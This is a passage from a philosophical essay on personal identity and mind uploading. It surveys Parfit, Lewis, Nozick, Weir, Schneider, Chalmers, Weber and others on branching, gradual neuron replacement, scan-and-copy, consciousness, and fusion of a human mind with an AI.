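The condition that nobody else is continuous with the original gives the answer "neither", but it makes survival depend on what happens elsewhere. Suppose Ruth has lived on Computer 1 for ten years when a technician in another country finds the old scan and starts Computer 2. By this criterion, Ruth ceases to exist at that moment and a new person begins to exist on Computer 1, though nothing in the machine has changed and her friends notice no difference. Parfit tells the same story about a traveler whose replica wakes up on Mars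 and lives there until scientists make another on Io, a moon of Jupiter.

Williams thought this refuted the criterion. He argued that whether a future person is me should depend only on the relation between that person and me, and that something as important as identity should not depend on a trivial fact. Letting the technician's click decide identity violates both requirements.

A test based on brains has the same trouble. If surgeons transplant one half of Parfit's brain but drop the other, he wakes up in the body that received the first half. If they transplant both halves into separate bodies, he wakes up in neither. A rule could require more than half of the original brain, since two people cannot both have that much, but survival would then depend on a few cells. A patient with slightly less than half a brain would also count as dead, even if their mental life continued normally. Parfit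 concludes that no plausible criterion of identity meets both of Williams's requirements.

His way out is to stop treating identity as what matters. He calls psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right kind of cause, R. He calls the fact that R holds to only one future person U. Personal identity, PI, is then the two together:

PI = R + U

Starting Computer 2 deprives Ruth of U but doesn't change R between her and the first copy. If the single upload would have given her what she wanted, a second copy somewhere else cannot take that away, so nearly all the value must lie in R. Parfit allows that U may make a small difference, because each copy would have a rival who wanted to write the same book and live with the same husband. But regarding a double upload as death would be like regarding a drug that doubled your years of life as death, except that the extra years run at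 the same time.

This is a powerful argument, but it supports uploading less than it appears to. Parfit's main example uses halves of a living brain, so the continuity has its normal cause. Parfit (1993) says that the argument neither requires nor supports his further claim that any cause of continuity is enough. Someone could therefore agree that identity is not what matters and still hold that what does matter requires a living brain. Otsuka (2016) takes a similar position. He thinks it rational to look forward to the experiences of a person who results from fission, the division of the brain, but not to those of a replica, because you become somebody else in fission, whereas a replica is somebody else who merely takes your place.

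Parfit's hardest case to accept is one in which the scanner leaves the original alive but damages his heart, so he has only a few days to live. He talks by video with his replica on Mars, who promises to love his wife, look after the children and finish his book. Parfit claims that the dying man's prospects are about as good as ordinary survival. This is correct if survival is measured by psychological connections, as Parfit measures it, because the replica lacks only the man's memories of the few days after the scan. Many people will feel that this measure ignores the one thing the dying man cares about, which is whether he himself will go on living.

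### Three attempts to keep identity important

Lewis held that a person is a series of short-lived stages joined by psychological links, and that two people can share stages as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. On this view, both people survive a double upload. There were two Ruths all along, and they shared every stage before the scan.

Parfit objects that this gives one of them the wrong person's future. Suppose Computer 2 fails after a week. The Ruth on it dies, although the stage she shared before the scan is still linked to a long life on Computer 1. She has all she wanted if only that link matters, but she has lost nearly everything if she has to be the person who lives that life.

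Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replies that she could not have wanted the right thing to begin with, because the two Ruths share every thought before the scan and so neither can wish that she in particular should survive. The closest wish they can have is plural, either the strong wish that all of us survive or the weak wish that at least one of us does. The weak wish comes true, and Lewis suspects that it is the one most of us have. He borrows an example from a novel by Justin Leiber, in which a kind of survival insurance records a customer's mind from time to time and, after a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into a fresh body. Anyone who would be fairly satisfied with that policy has the weak wish.

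The reply is ingenious, but it requires a strange way of counting people. Mark Johnston objects that the number of people at a time should depend only on facts up to that time. On Lewis's view, whether one woman or two sat down to breakfast on the day of the scan depends on what a technician does ten years later. The problem is worse with software, because nobody could ever rule out another copy.

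In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick allowed identity to depend on other people. He held that a later person is you if she continues you more closely than anyone else does, and closely enough. If two candidates tie, neither is you. This handles the harmless scanner well, because the woman who walks out continues the original more closely than the copy does, and so is the original. If the scan had killed her, the copy might have been the original instead. But the theory also implies that if the file on Computer 2 lacks the memory of one holiday, Computer 1 runs Ruth, whereas if both files are perfect, she has ceased to exist. Williams would rightly object that a holiday is too trivial to decide whether she survives.

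According to Weir, Johnston responds that Ruth could reasonably extend her self-concern to both copies, though neither is her, but that we should not infer from such a bizarre case that identity is unimportant in ordinary ones. Garrett's *Johnston on fission* (2004) lists this among Johnston's claims and finds his reasons for it inadequate. Johnston's view still seems sensible as advice to people who will never branch, but it is less useful to someone who hopes to keep a running backup copy of themselves.

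### Weir's dilemma

Weir uses Parfit's conclusion to argue against people who want to become posthuman. He distinguishes two views of identity. On the *non-reductive* view, identity is a further fact beyond all the physical and psychological facts, and there is always a definite answer as to whether someone has survived. Something like an indivisible soul would account for this. On the *reductive* view, identity consists only in physical and psychological continuities. Asking whether you would survive having half your brain replaced with silicon may then be like asking whether England was the same nation after 1066. Someone who knows all the continuities knows all the facts, and can only decide whether to use the word "same".

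His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The usual reason for wanting to become posthuman is to escape death and enjoy a much better life. This assumes that one's own future existence matters a great deal.
2. One's own future existence matters that much only if the non-reductive view is true.
3. The usual reason for thinking that one *can* become posthuman is that a person consists in patterns which a machine could preserve. This assumes the reductive view.
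4. The two views are incompatible.
5. So the usual case for becoming posthuman is incoherent.

Weir's claims about what transhumanists say are fair. Nick Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", which advertises a blissful future, is signed "Your Possible Future Self", and the *Transhumanist FAQ* describes it as widely accepted that a person survives if certain information patterns and causal links do. Weir's argument depends on the claim that survival matters so much only on the non-reductive view, and for this Weir relies on Parfit. If identity is partly a matter of where we choose to draw a line, nothing important can depend on it, and the double upload supports the same conclusion.

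But Parfit thought continuities had some value. Parfit (1982) discusses Richard Swinburne's claim that if identity is nothing more than continuity, we ought to be indifferent to whether we live or die, and calls such claims "too strong". Weir answers that the value continuities still have is modest compared with the value people ordinarily place on surviving.

If the reductive view is true, ordinary survival until Friday consists in continuities, just as survival through uploading does. Unless their cause matters, these continuities are worth as much on a computer as in a hospital bed, so a reductionist who takes antibiotics to stay alive has the same kind of reason to upload. Survival may be worth less than she used to think, but that is true for everyone, including people who never upload.

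Weir argues more convincingly that the value shrinks as the links weaken. Someone who cares about the links should therefore change herself cautiously, choosing enhancements that preserve as many of them as possible. The upgrade arithmetic supports him, because the superhuman pleasures in the advertisements belong to someone many upgrades away, with whom the customer might share a tenth of her present links or fewer. The dilemma is therefore a much stronger objection to the promise of being transformed than to the promise of living longer.

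Weir considers three ways out. In one, a transhumanist keeps the reductive view and insists that identity matters anyway. Ernest Sosa compares this transhumanist to someone who loves cubes and learns that they are just six-sided solids with square faces. She should respond by loving six-sided solids with square faces rather than by giving up her love of cubes. Weir prefers the example of someone who values amethyst because he believes it magically prevents drunkenness, and who then learns that it is ordinary violet quartz. He has good reason to reconsider whether amethyst is worth valuing.

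Which comparison fits depends on why people value survival. The amethyst collector wanted the magic, but a mother who wants to see her daughter grow up may never have had an opinion about further facts, and learning that there are none would not obviously give her a reason to care less about surviving. So Weir has not refuted Sosa. His stronger point is that Sosa has to treat a double upload as being as bad as death. Johnston avoids that result only by granting that identity doesn't matter in bizarre cases, which transhumanists propose to make common.

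Lewis's theory might also seem to help, because he meant it to let both identity and continuity matter. Weir says that Lewis conceded defeat by admitting that a person about to branch can rationally want only that someone be continuous with her. This overstates the concession. Lewis admits that she cannot have the ordinary wish for her own survival, but he thinks the weak plural wish is close enough to common sense for his reconciliation to succeed. Weir also mentions a proposal that persons are types, like a novel with many printed copies, so that Ruth could be on both computers. As he says, most people think of themselves as particular things, and Ruth, unlike a novel, could end up in a different mood on each computer.

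Alternatively, the transhumanist could adopt the non-reductive view and argue that she would survive the change. David Chalmers's argument from slow uploading is the main attempt to show this, and Weir rejects it. He also denies that a superintelligent AI could settle the question, because if identity is independent of all the physical and psychological facts, it can't be computed from them. He recommends changing as little as possible, to avoid accidentally replacing the original person with a replica. But this independence also undermines his advice, because if nobody can track souls, nobody knows that they stay through small changes and leave during large ones. At most, his advice is supported by the resemblance between small changes and the ones everybody already assumes they survive.

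The last option for transhumanists is to stop promising survival and value the continuities for themselves. Bostrom hints at this when he writes that preserving personal identity "is not everything". Weir thinks few people would be interested, and reports that he sees no appeal in leaving digital replicas of himself to posterity if none of them is him. His own preference is weak evidence of what other people would want. But he is right that a transhumanist who took this option would have to give up most of the rhetoric about the tragedy of death, since what she offers does not, strictly speaking, prevent anyone from dying.

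### Schneider's objection to persons as patterns

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues against the claim that a pattern is enough for identity. She calls this claim patternism in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*. Patternism treats a person as the program that their brain runs, including their memories and ways of perceiving and reasoning. In the best-known image of the idea, Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream.

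Schneider's counterexample comes from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumor, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to begin a new life, but after the scan he is still in his old body and still dying. The android lives as Jake Sullivan, and the man who was scanned goes to a colony on the moon. Both have the pattern, but they are two people, so having the pattern cannot be enough to make someone Jake.

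Schneider suggests that patternism may also need to require a continuous path through space and time. The man who walks out of the laboratory and flies to the moon follows such a path, whereas the android, if it were Jake, would have jumped from the scanner to another place. But a patternist who adds this requirement has to give up the idea that people can survive uploading, because no upload satisfies it.

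Jake's case in *Mindscan* refutes the simple claim "same pattern, same person." A patternist can instead adopt Parfit's criterion, under which the android is not Jake because someone else is also continuous with him. *Mindscan* doesn't refute this version, which implies that Jake would survive a scan that destroyed his brain and produced a single copy. The drawback is that Jake's survival then depends on whether the scanner spares his body. Schneider's addition does not entirely avoid such problems, since each half of a divided brain follows a continuous path into its new body.

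I think the best reply to Schneider on Lewis's behalf is that Jake's dismay shows that the man in the scanner is not the android, but doesn't rule out that someone who lay down there got up as the android. On Lewis's account, two people lay in the scanner and shared every thought, and one of them was bound to be disappointed. The android remembers lying down just as vividly, and from its point of view the procedure worked. The company sold Leiber's survival insurance, which satisfies the wish that at least one of us should live. Schneider could fairly answthat no company would describe the procedure that way to its customers. The reply also works only for someone who can accept that the number of people in the scanner depended on what happened next.

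### Verdicts on cases B, C and E

| Test | B: part-by-part replacement | C: one copy | C: two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological criterion, normal cause | Person ends, in no exact month | Person ends | Person ends |
| Psychological criterion, any reliable cause | Survives | Survives | Person ends |
| Two people can share stages (Lewis) | Survives | Survives | Two people survive |
| Closest continuer (Nozick) | Survives | Survives if the copy is close enough | Person ends |
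| Pattern plus a continuous path | Survives | Person ends | Person ends |
| Non-reductive view | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Relation R, with any cause (Parfit) | What matters is kept | What matters is kept | What matters is kept |

Case B does well because the surgeons change the patient's cells without disturbing her psychological connections. She forgets no more over the 100 months than anyone else would, so she remains far better connected to her earlier self than the woman with seven upgrades. She fails only if psychological continuity requires a living brain.

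For a single copy in case C, the tests disagree about whether a reliable scanner is a good enough cause and whether a person's path through space and time can have a gap. With two copies, most of the tests imply that the original person has ceased to exist, though Parfit would say this hardly matters. Anyone who trusts the scanner and wants to survive the process therefore has strong reason to make sure that nobody ever runs a second copy, but a follower of Parfit needn't guard the file.

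In case E there is no original to survive, and none of the people who wrote the training text continues as the AI. The AI may hold some belief partly because a particular woman once argued for it online, which is a causal link of a sort. But strong connectedness requires at least half of the links that normally hold over a day, and she has only one or a handful. Millions of other writers also have the same claim to live on in the AI. Supporters of uploading can therefore count the uploads in C as continuing human minds without counting the AI in E, provided they can defend the view that a reliable scanner is an adequate cause.

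## Comparing part-by-part replacement with copying

Many people who would refuse a destructive scan think they could survive a slow replacement of their brain cells. One defense of the scan is that if they are right about slow replacement, and speeding it up changes nothing important, they are wrong to fear the scan.

### Chalmers's argument from slow uploading

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a man named Dave who goes through case B, with silicon circuits replacing 1% of his brain each month for 100 months. If Daveₙ is whoever exists after n months, the argument runs:

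1. For every n below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If that is so, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

Premise 2 follows from the transitivity of identity, so an opponent will probably attack premise 1. The opponent then seems to have to pick a month in which the operation killed Dave, although he felt nothing and his friends noticed nothing. Chalmers then divides the operation into smaller steps. If the 63rd operation was fatal, one can ask which part of it was fatal, and keep dividing that part until the opponent has to say that replacing a single cell killed Dave. Brain cells die every day, so on that view any of us might have died last week without knowing it.

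The opponent could say instead that Dave dies gradually. Chalmers replies that the matter in everybody's brain changes over the years, and we don't conclude that everybody is slowly dying. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because most neurons in the human cortex last a lifetime. The living cell replaces the molecules inside it, using material from food, but no part of anyone's brain is naturally replaced by a factory-made device.

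Chalmers also argues from the continuity of consciousness. Suppose Dave is awake the whole time. Replacing one cell doesn't interrupt his consciousness. If nothing interrupts it, he has a single stream of consciousness from start to finish, so he is still there at the end.

Chalmers argues that Dave survives the 100-month replacement, then considers faster ones. It is hard to see why an operation lasting hours should kill Dave if one lasting years did not, or why minutes should be worse than hours. Chalmers is less sure about the limiting case, in which the whole brain is replaced instantly. He thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the partly replaced brains in a gradual process help the person survive, and instant replacement has no such intermediate stages. He says he would happily upload slowly but would hesitate before a destructive scan.

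### Weir's objections

Weir denies that this argument could reassure someone who holds the non-reductive view of identity. In one objection, he says he could probably survive if a Lego brick replaced 1% of his brain, since people survive head injuries of about that size, but it doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. One can reply that bricks do nothing, so Weir would lose his speech and memory as they accumulated, whereas Dave loses nothing. Weir answers that this difference matters only if preserving a brain's functions preserves the person, which is what Chalmers set out to prove. That is a fair answer to anyone who claims to be neutral about what a person is, but it has little force against a follower of Parfit, who already thinks that psychological links are what count and can explain why the bricks would be fatal and the circuits would not.

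Weir takes two more objections from Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider. Somebody could be conscious at every moment of the 100 months, but the early experiences could be Dave's and the later ones a new mind's. If a stream of consciousness counts as continuous only when it belongs to one mind, then working circuits don't guarantee that the stream is continuous. If it can pass to a new mind and still count as continuous, then a continuous stream doesn't guarantee that Dave survives. Corabi and Schneider also dismiss Chalmers's prediction that slow uploading will convince most people once their friends come home from the clinic and behave normally, because a perfect impostor would convince them just as well.

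Finally, Weir turns to a counterargument that Chalmers himself supplies. If a scan leaves Dave alive, the digital copy isn't Dave, and killing the original afterwards would hardly turn the copy into him. So the copy isn't Dave when the scan is destructive either. Weir says the same argument shows that Dave doesn't survive slow replacement, because that process also creates a replica and destroys the original. But a defender of slow replacement rejects that description. Dave's doctors never build a second brain, and at no point in the 100 months are there two candidates for being Dave.

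### The same operation in a day and in a second

In Case B, surgeons replace the brain's 86 billion cells over 100 months, or about 330 a second. To finish in a day, they would have to replace about a million a second. The same artificial brain would end up in the same skull at either speed, or if they replaced every cell within one second. Someone who thinks the 100-month version is safe and the one-second version is fatal would need to explain what makes the difference.

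In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) argue that gradual replacement preserves personal identity no better than scan-and-copy. They assume that both procedures produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom, and differ only in how they produce it. They then connect the two through instant replacement, in which tiny devices settle beside the neurons, learn what each neuron does, and all take over at once.

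Instant replacement moves each neuron's function a short distance, even though it seems safer than scan-and-copy because the new brain is where the old one was. A device can't occupy the same space as a working neuron, so it sits perhaps 10 to 100 microns away. If moving the function 50 microns is safe and moving it five meters is fatal, then either survival stops at some exact distance or there is a range of distances at which the patient partly survives and a new person partly comes into existence. Wiley and Koene find both ideas indefensible, given that the resulting brains are identical.

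They add that the small jumps total hundreds or even thousands of kilometers across the whole brain. The arithmetic is right (86 billion jumps of 10 microns make 860 kilometers), but the total proves nothing. If 60,000 people in a stadium each moved half a meter to the left, their moves would add up to 30 kilometers even though everyone would still be in the stadium.

Wiley and Koene reason about speed in the same way. If replacing 330 cells a second is safe and replacing 86 billion a second is fatal, there is either a precise fatal rate in between or a range of rates at which the patient half survives, and no examination of the finished brain could reveal which. They conclude that slow replacement and scan-and-copy deserve the same verdict, and they prefer to call both survival, on the view that a person is a type, like a novel. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, agrees that uploading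 is possible only if a mind is an abstract thing of this kind, but points out that the leading theories of personal identity take a mind to be a concrete particular. Someone who is certain that copying is death could also use the argument for equal treatment to conclude that case B is death.

Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, defends the ordinary preference for slow replacement. We already regard a car that gets new parts over many years as the same car, but if mechanics throw everything out overnight and build the same model from new parts, we regard the result as a different car. Weber thinks the important factor is how far an object brings about its own later states, which philosophers call immanent causation, rather than speed itself. In a slow replacement, each new cell joins a brain that is mostly well established, and the early replacements have been working for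 years by the time the last original neurons go. After an instant replacement, no part of the new brain was doing any thinking a moment before.

This also explains why two processes with identical results can differ in whether they preserve the original. If one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled to dust and somebody arranged the same matter in the same shape, we would have an exact replica, not the original.

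Chalmers questions how far conclusions about ships and cars apply to people, because whether a rebuilt ship is the same ship may only be a question about how to use words. Weber would say that human survival is a natural phenomenon like any other, and that anyone who exempts it from the rules for other objects should explain why.

Weber illustrates the effect of speed with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become established. If one part changes per unit of time, 97% of the parts are established at a typical moment. At five parts per unit the figure is 85%, and at ten it is 70%. These figures fit the formula 1 − s/T, where s is the time a new part takes to become established and T is the length of the whole replacement. Weber gives no value of s for neurons, so the table shows results for two possible values.

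| Length of the whole replacement | Cells replaced per second | Lowest share established, if a cell needs an hour | Lowest share established, if a cell needs a hundredth of a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 months | About 330 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| One day | About 1 million | About 96% | Over 99.99% |
| One second | 86 billion | 0% | 99% |

A neuron can receive a signal and pass one on in about a hundredth of a second. Weber writes that artificial neurons become established by taking part in the brain's work, which suggests this happens quickly. If one exchange of signals is enough, even the one-second operation is safe, and only simultaneous replacement is fatal. So Weber gives a good reason to distinguish case B from case C, but much less reason to distinguish replacement over eight years from replacement over an afternoon.

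### Parfit's Combined Spectrum

Weber admits that at some rates of replacement it may be indeterminate whether the patient survives. Wiley and Koene would count this against him. But Parfit's Combined Spectrum shows that a difference can be real without having a sharp boundary.

Parfit imagines a range of operations in which surgeons replace some proportion of his cells and change the same proportion of his memories and character, up to a complete replacement that produces someone just like Greta Garbo. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set out the range in steps of 1%. The person who wakes up after the smallest operation is obviously Parfit, with a few strange memories, while the person who wakes up after the complete replacement is obviously not, since nothing of him is left. Yet no single step seems large enough to turn one person into another.

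If every patient in the range were Parfit, he could wake up as Garbo. If he died at an exact step, a few cells and a memory or two would decide whether he survived, and nobody could ever discover which step it was. Pomona College's *Parfit’s combined spectrum* explains that the case targets Williams's claim that questions about personal identity must have definite answers. In the middle of the range they have none, and Parfit says any answer we decided to give there would be arbitrary.

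Wiley and Koene can reply that everyone agrees Garbo isn't Parfit, whereas people disagree about whether the two ends differ at all in the case of uploading. They are right, so the Combined Spectrum can't show that speed matters. But it does show that our inability to name a fatal rate doesn't prove that speed is irrelevant.

In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) supposes that half, three-quarters or nine-tenths of his cells will be replaced with exact duplicates before tomorrow. He calls it an empty question whether the person who wakes up will be him, like asking whether a club that stopped meeting and started again years later with the same name and rules is the same club. The idea that the question might have no answer is hard for a patient to accept, because most people feel sure that a pain tomorrow will either be theirs or not. Parfit agrees that it makes no sense to call the pain partly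 his.

Weber thinks this conviction has a psychological explanation. We imagine such operations from the inside, and nobody can imagine half having an experience, so indeterminate survival would seem impossible even if it were possible. A patient persuaded by this should stop asking the surgeon which rate of replacement is fatal. She could instead ask a question that has an answer, such as how long each new cell will work alongside the old ones.

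### Could an artificial cell become part of an organism?

Weber assumes that an artificial neuron can become part of a brain by doing a neuron's work. Animalists have a reason to deny this. On the kind of view Eric Olson defends, a thing is part of an organism only if it takes part in the organism's life processes, such as taking in nutrients and repairing tissue. Unlike a neuron, a silicon cell that runs on a battery and never repairs itself does not take part in these processes, however well it passes on signals. On this view, a woman with a steel hip is, strictly speaking, an animal with some steel inside her, and the patient in case B ends up as an animal with a computer in her skull.

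Olson's main argument for animalism starts from the premise that a human animal is sitting in your chair. It has a healthy brain, so presumably it thinks. But you are the only thinker in the chair, so you must be the animal. Anyone who rejects this has to say that there is no animal there, that it can't think despite having a healthy brain, or that the chair holds two thinkers who each take themselves to be you.

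The usual objection uses a brain transplant. Most people think that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, you would go with it. Weber describes a starker version, similar to Sauchelli's example of people reduced to their brains, in which surgeons destroy the rest of your body. Your mental life continues, so it is hard to deny that you still exist.

Olson accepts that if your brain were transplanted, you would stay behind with an empty skull. On his view the brain is an organ, and moving it would not move you, just as moving your liver would not. He thinks we believe otherwise because the recipient would have your memories and love your family, so you would care about him the way people normally care about themselves, and we mistake this concern for identity. Other defenders of a biological view, such as Rory Madden, say that the organism survives as long as its brain does, because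 the brain sustains the abilities characteristic of the organism's kind.

On Olson's version, if a human organism can survive without its brain, then in case B it can also survive with a machine in the brain's place, provided the machine keeps the heart and lungs going. Weber notes that the standard biological view may therefore allow a person to survive slow replacement but not a scan that destroys the whole organism. But if the artificial cells never become part of the animal, then by month 100 the animal has stopped thinking, and a device in its head does the thinking. The patient would be alive in the way that someone in a permanent coma is alive, while the device used her mouth to say that she felt fine. The speed of the operation would not change this.

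Some philosophers of biology, including John Dupré, think that an organism is a process rather than a thing. A living body lasts by renewing its material, much as a candle flame lasts while the gas in it constantly changes. On this view, replacing parts seems less threatening, because an organism stays in existence by changing. But the body's activity of maintaining itself has to continue, and a battery-powered cell contributes nothing to that activity, even if it performs the same function as the cell it replaces.

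Both views would be more favorable to artificial cells that lived on blood sugar and rebuilt themselves. Case B requires only that the cells be artificial and send the right signals, so an animalist could accept the procedure if engineers made the cells alive.

### Would anyone be conscious at the end?

Perhaps nobody at all wakes up after the operation. The finished brain might talk and behave exactly as the patient did and feel nothing.

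Chalmers uses slow replacement to argue against this. If the artificial brain isn't conscious, the patient's consciousness either stopped suddenly or faded. A sudden stop would mean that replacing a single cell ended a full mental life. Fading is the more serious possibility. Halfway through, the patient might see only in black and white, or hear nothing. But the artificial cells send the same signals as the originals, so she would still praise the colors of a sunset without noticing that she no longer saw them. She would be attentive and rational, but completely wrong about what she was experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes she stays fully conscious throughout.

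If so, consciousness depends on how a system is organized, not on what it is made of, and a good enough simulation would be conscious too. Chalmers thinks simulating consciousness is like simulating a computer, which produces a real computer, rather than like simulating a rainstorm, which doesn't make anything wet. He admits that nobody understands how silicon could be conscious, but says nobody understands how neurons could be either.

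Biological theorists hold that only living tissue can be conscious, and some tie consciousness to the processes that keep an organism alive. John Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), described a patient in a similar operation who realizes that he is going blind, tries to say so, and hears his own voice report that he can see. This version is hard to defend because, if every cell behaves as before, nothing in the brain corresponds to the patient's horrified realization.

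A more careful opponent would say that the patient realizes nothing because her beliefs about her experience fade along with it. People can be badly wrong about their own experience, and some patients blinded by brain damage insist that they can see. But their brains are malfunctioning, whereas the brain in case B works perfectly at every stage. Chalmers has shown that the biological view has a very strange consequence, which is a reason to doubt the view but does not refute it.

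Some theories treat cases B and C differently. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical pattern of causes and effects within a system. A network of artificial cells with the same connections as a brain might then be conscious, while an ordinary computer simulating that brain would not be.

Slow replacement would at least allow the patient to stop at month 50, but she would have no sign that she should. Chalmers remarks that we have no "consciousness meter", and his argument assumes that the patient reports the same things whether or not her experience is fading, so an interview could not detect the loss.

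### How philosophers and the public judge

Chalmers reports the results of the 2009 PhilPapers survey, in which 931 professional philosophers gave their views on well-known questions. The survey did not ask about uploading, but it did ask whether teletransportation, which destroys a traveler and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere out of new matter, is survival or death. Including those who only leaned toward an answer, 38% chose survival and 31% chose death. Many of the rest were unsure or thought there was no fact of the matter.

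The answers depended heavily on respondents' theories of personal identity. Among philosophers who favored a psychological view, 67% chose survival and 22% chose death. Among those who favored a biological view, 12% chose survival and 70% chose death. Among those who favored a further-fact view, 33% chose survival and 47% chose death.

The 2020 survey included uploading, which it described as the replacement of a brain by a digital emulation. A little over half of the respondents chose death and just over a quarter chose survival, so they were much more pessimistic about uploading than about teletransportation. Doubts about machine consciousness may explain part of the gap, since a teletransported traveler still has a living brain. The question didn't specify whether the replacement was fast or slow, so the result can't be used to tell whether philosophers prefer case B to case C.

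Most experiments with the general public have tested related cases. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri (2018) found that people consistently judged that the same person existed in two places at once, which most philosophers think is impossible. Ordinary people may therefore be less troubled by a double upload than the literature suggests.

None of these judgments shows who survives. Parfit, in *The unimportance of identity*, says that imagined cases help us discover "not what the truth is, but what we believe". Those beliefs still matter to a clinic obtaining informed consent, since most patients will assume there is a definite answer to whether they will wake up. But a philosopher with a psychological theory of identity may call teletransportation survival only because her theory implies it, in which case her answer isn't independent evidence for the theory.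 If Chalmers is right that opinion will shift once people have friends with artificial brains, the shift won't be evidence either, because the friends would behave the same way whether or not they were the original people.

### Verdicts on cases B and C

On each of these accounts of survival, the patient in case B does at least as well as the patient in case C. The looser psychological tests and the further-fact view treat B and a single upload alike. If survival requires her brain to cause its own later states, she survives B but dies in C. If she is an organism, she dies in C when her body does but survives B, though possibly as the unthinking host of a machine. Consciousness is also more likely in B, since some theories allow it in a physical network of artificial cells but not in software.

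If case B took a day, these verdicts would stay the same unless new cells needed many hours to settle in. If it took only a second, Weber's reason for preferring B to C might disappear.

Someone who has to choose between B and C should therefore choose B, even if she suspects that Wiley and Koene are right, because if they are, she loses only time by going slowly. But a healthy person can also keep the brain she has. For her, even a modest chance of becoming a machine that feels nothing but produces reports that all is well is a strong reason to decline both procedures. It is a much weaker reason for someone whose brain is already failing.

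## Judging a mind that is part human and part AI

Part-by-part replacement and uploading both begin with one mind, whereas the successor in Case D has two predecessors, a human brain and a separately trained AI. When both predecessors are people, philosophers call this fusion. Fusion reverses the problem of the double upload, because two people have only one candidate successor between them.

### Fusion between two people

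Parfit introduced the case of two people fusing into one in his 1971 paper *Personal Identity* and returned to it in *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose Anna and Ben fall unconscious, their bodies grow into one, and one person wakes up. That person seems to remember living both lives, and no memories have to be lost.

The person who wakes up cannot be identical with both Anna and Ben, because then Anna would have been Ben all along. Requiring that nobody else be continuous with the original person rules out a second successor but not a second predecessor, so the 1971 paper uses a broader condition. It requires that nobody else living at the same time as either the earlier or the later person is continuous with the other. Ben lived at the same time as Anna and is continuous with the person who wakes up, so Anna is not that person, and by the same reasoning neither is Ben.

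Pruss (2018) considers the alternatives in a blog post. One is that only Anna or only Ben survives and we can't know which, but that requires a fact about identity beyond memory, brain or body, which the usual theories were meant to avoid. Another is that Anna and Ben were a single person all along, in two places. Whether they are two people today would then depend on whether they will fuse next year, which Pruss rejects as absurd. Lewis can say instead that both people survive and share every later stage. His view looks better here than it does in branching, since the number of people at any time depends only on what has already happened. But it still implies that what seems to be one person after the fusion is two.

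Parfit prefers to say that the person who wakes up is neither Anna nor Ben. He denies that this makes fusion as bad as death, but admits that something is lost, because any two people have desires that clash. If Anna wants to see Venice and Ben wants to see Padua, the new person can visit both. But if Anna hates red hair and always votes Labour, while Ben loves red hair and always votes Conservative, the new person will be indifferent to red hair and a floating voter. Opposing desires of equal strength cancel out, and if one is stronger, it survives in a weakened form.

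Parfit argues that fusion need not be like dying. Many people welcome treatments that change their character, and only the very self-satisfied would think of such a change as death. People could also choose a fusion partner as carefully as they choose a husband or wife, perhaps after a "trial fusion". In *Reasons and Persons* he adds that fusion's value to Anna depends on how closely she is connected to the new person and what she thinks of that person's features. She might welcome losing her laziness and her fear of flying. But a man who cares only about socialism and Wagner should dread fusing with a Conservative who hates Wagner, since the resulting person would care about neither.

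The comparison with marriage is weaker than it looks, because a person who fuses with another no longer exists afterwards and so cannot leave, as a spouse can. Parfit's argument shows that a well-matched fusion could be much better than death, but that is little comfort to anyone who cannot choose the partner.

### When the partner is an AI

The 1971 condition excludes only a rival *person*. If the AI in case D has never been a person, the woman is the only person continuous with the successor, and the logic of identity allows her to be the successor. Joining the AI is then like a very large upgrade, which she survives if enough of her psychological links are preserved at each step. If the AI was already a person with a life to remember, joining it is a fusion, and she is not the successor.

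Her survival would therefore depend on whether the AI had been a person, even if the same things happened in her own brain either way. Williams would object to this, as he objected to the idea that whether the first copy is Ruth depends on whether there is a second. Parfit could reply that the woman's links to the successor are equally strong in both cases, so she has equally good reason to care about the successor.

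An AI also need not compromise as Ben does. Parfit assumes that when two desires clash, both give way to some extent. Engineers might give an AI aims that never weaken, so the woman's desires would give way in every conflict. They could also change those aims in an update after she had joined, which nobody could do to Ben. One AI model could also join with a million people, whose successors would grow more alike as the model did more of their thinking.

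### Tools, extended minds and single subjects

Most uses of AI are nothing like fusion. A person can use a tool that never becomes part of her mind, and even something that did become part of it might not be a second mind joining with hers.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended that second possibility in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas his friend Inga simply remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto already believed the museum was at that address before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They list four features that make it part of his mind:

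1. He always has it with him and regularly uses it.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically trusts what he finds.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

They were unsure whether the last feature was necessary, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that being connected to a mind does not make something part of it. They also think that a mental state must have meaning in its own right, whereas the marks in a notebook have meaning only because people agree on how to read them. Robert Rupert argues that human memory has detailed features that notebooks lack, such as the way old memories interfere with new ones. He thinks it is simpler to say that Otto has an ordinary mind that relies heavily on a notebook. Defenders reply that a Martian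 with an unusual memory would still have beliefs. The two sides disagree partly about how closely something must resemble a brain to count as part of a mind.

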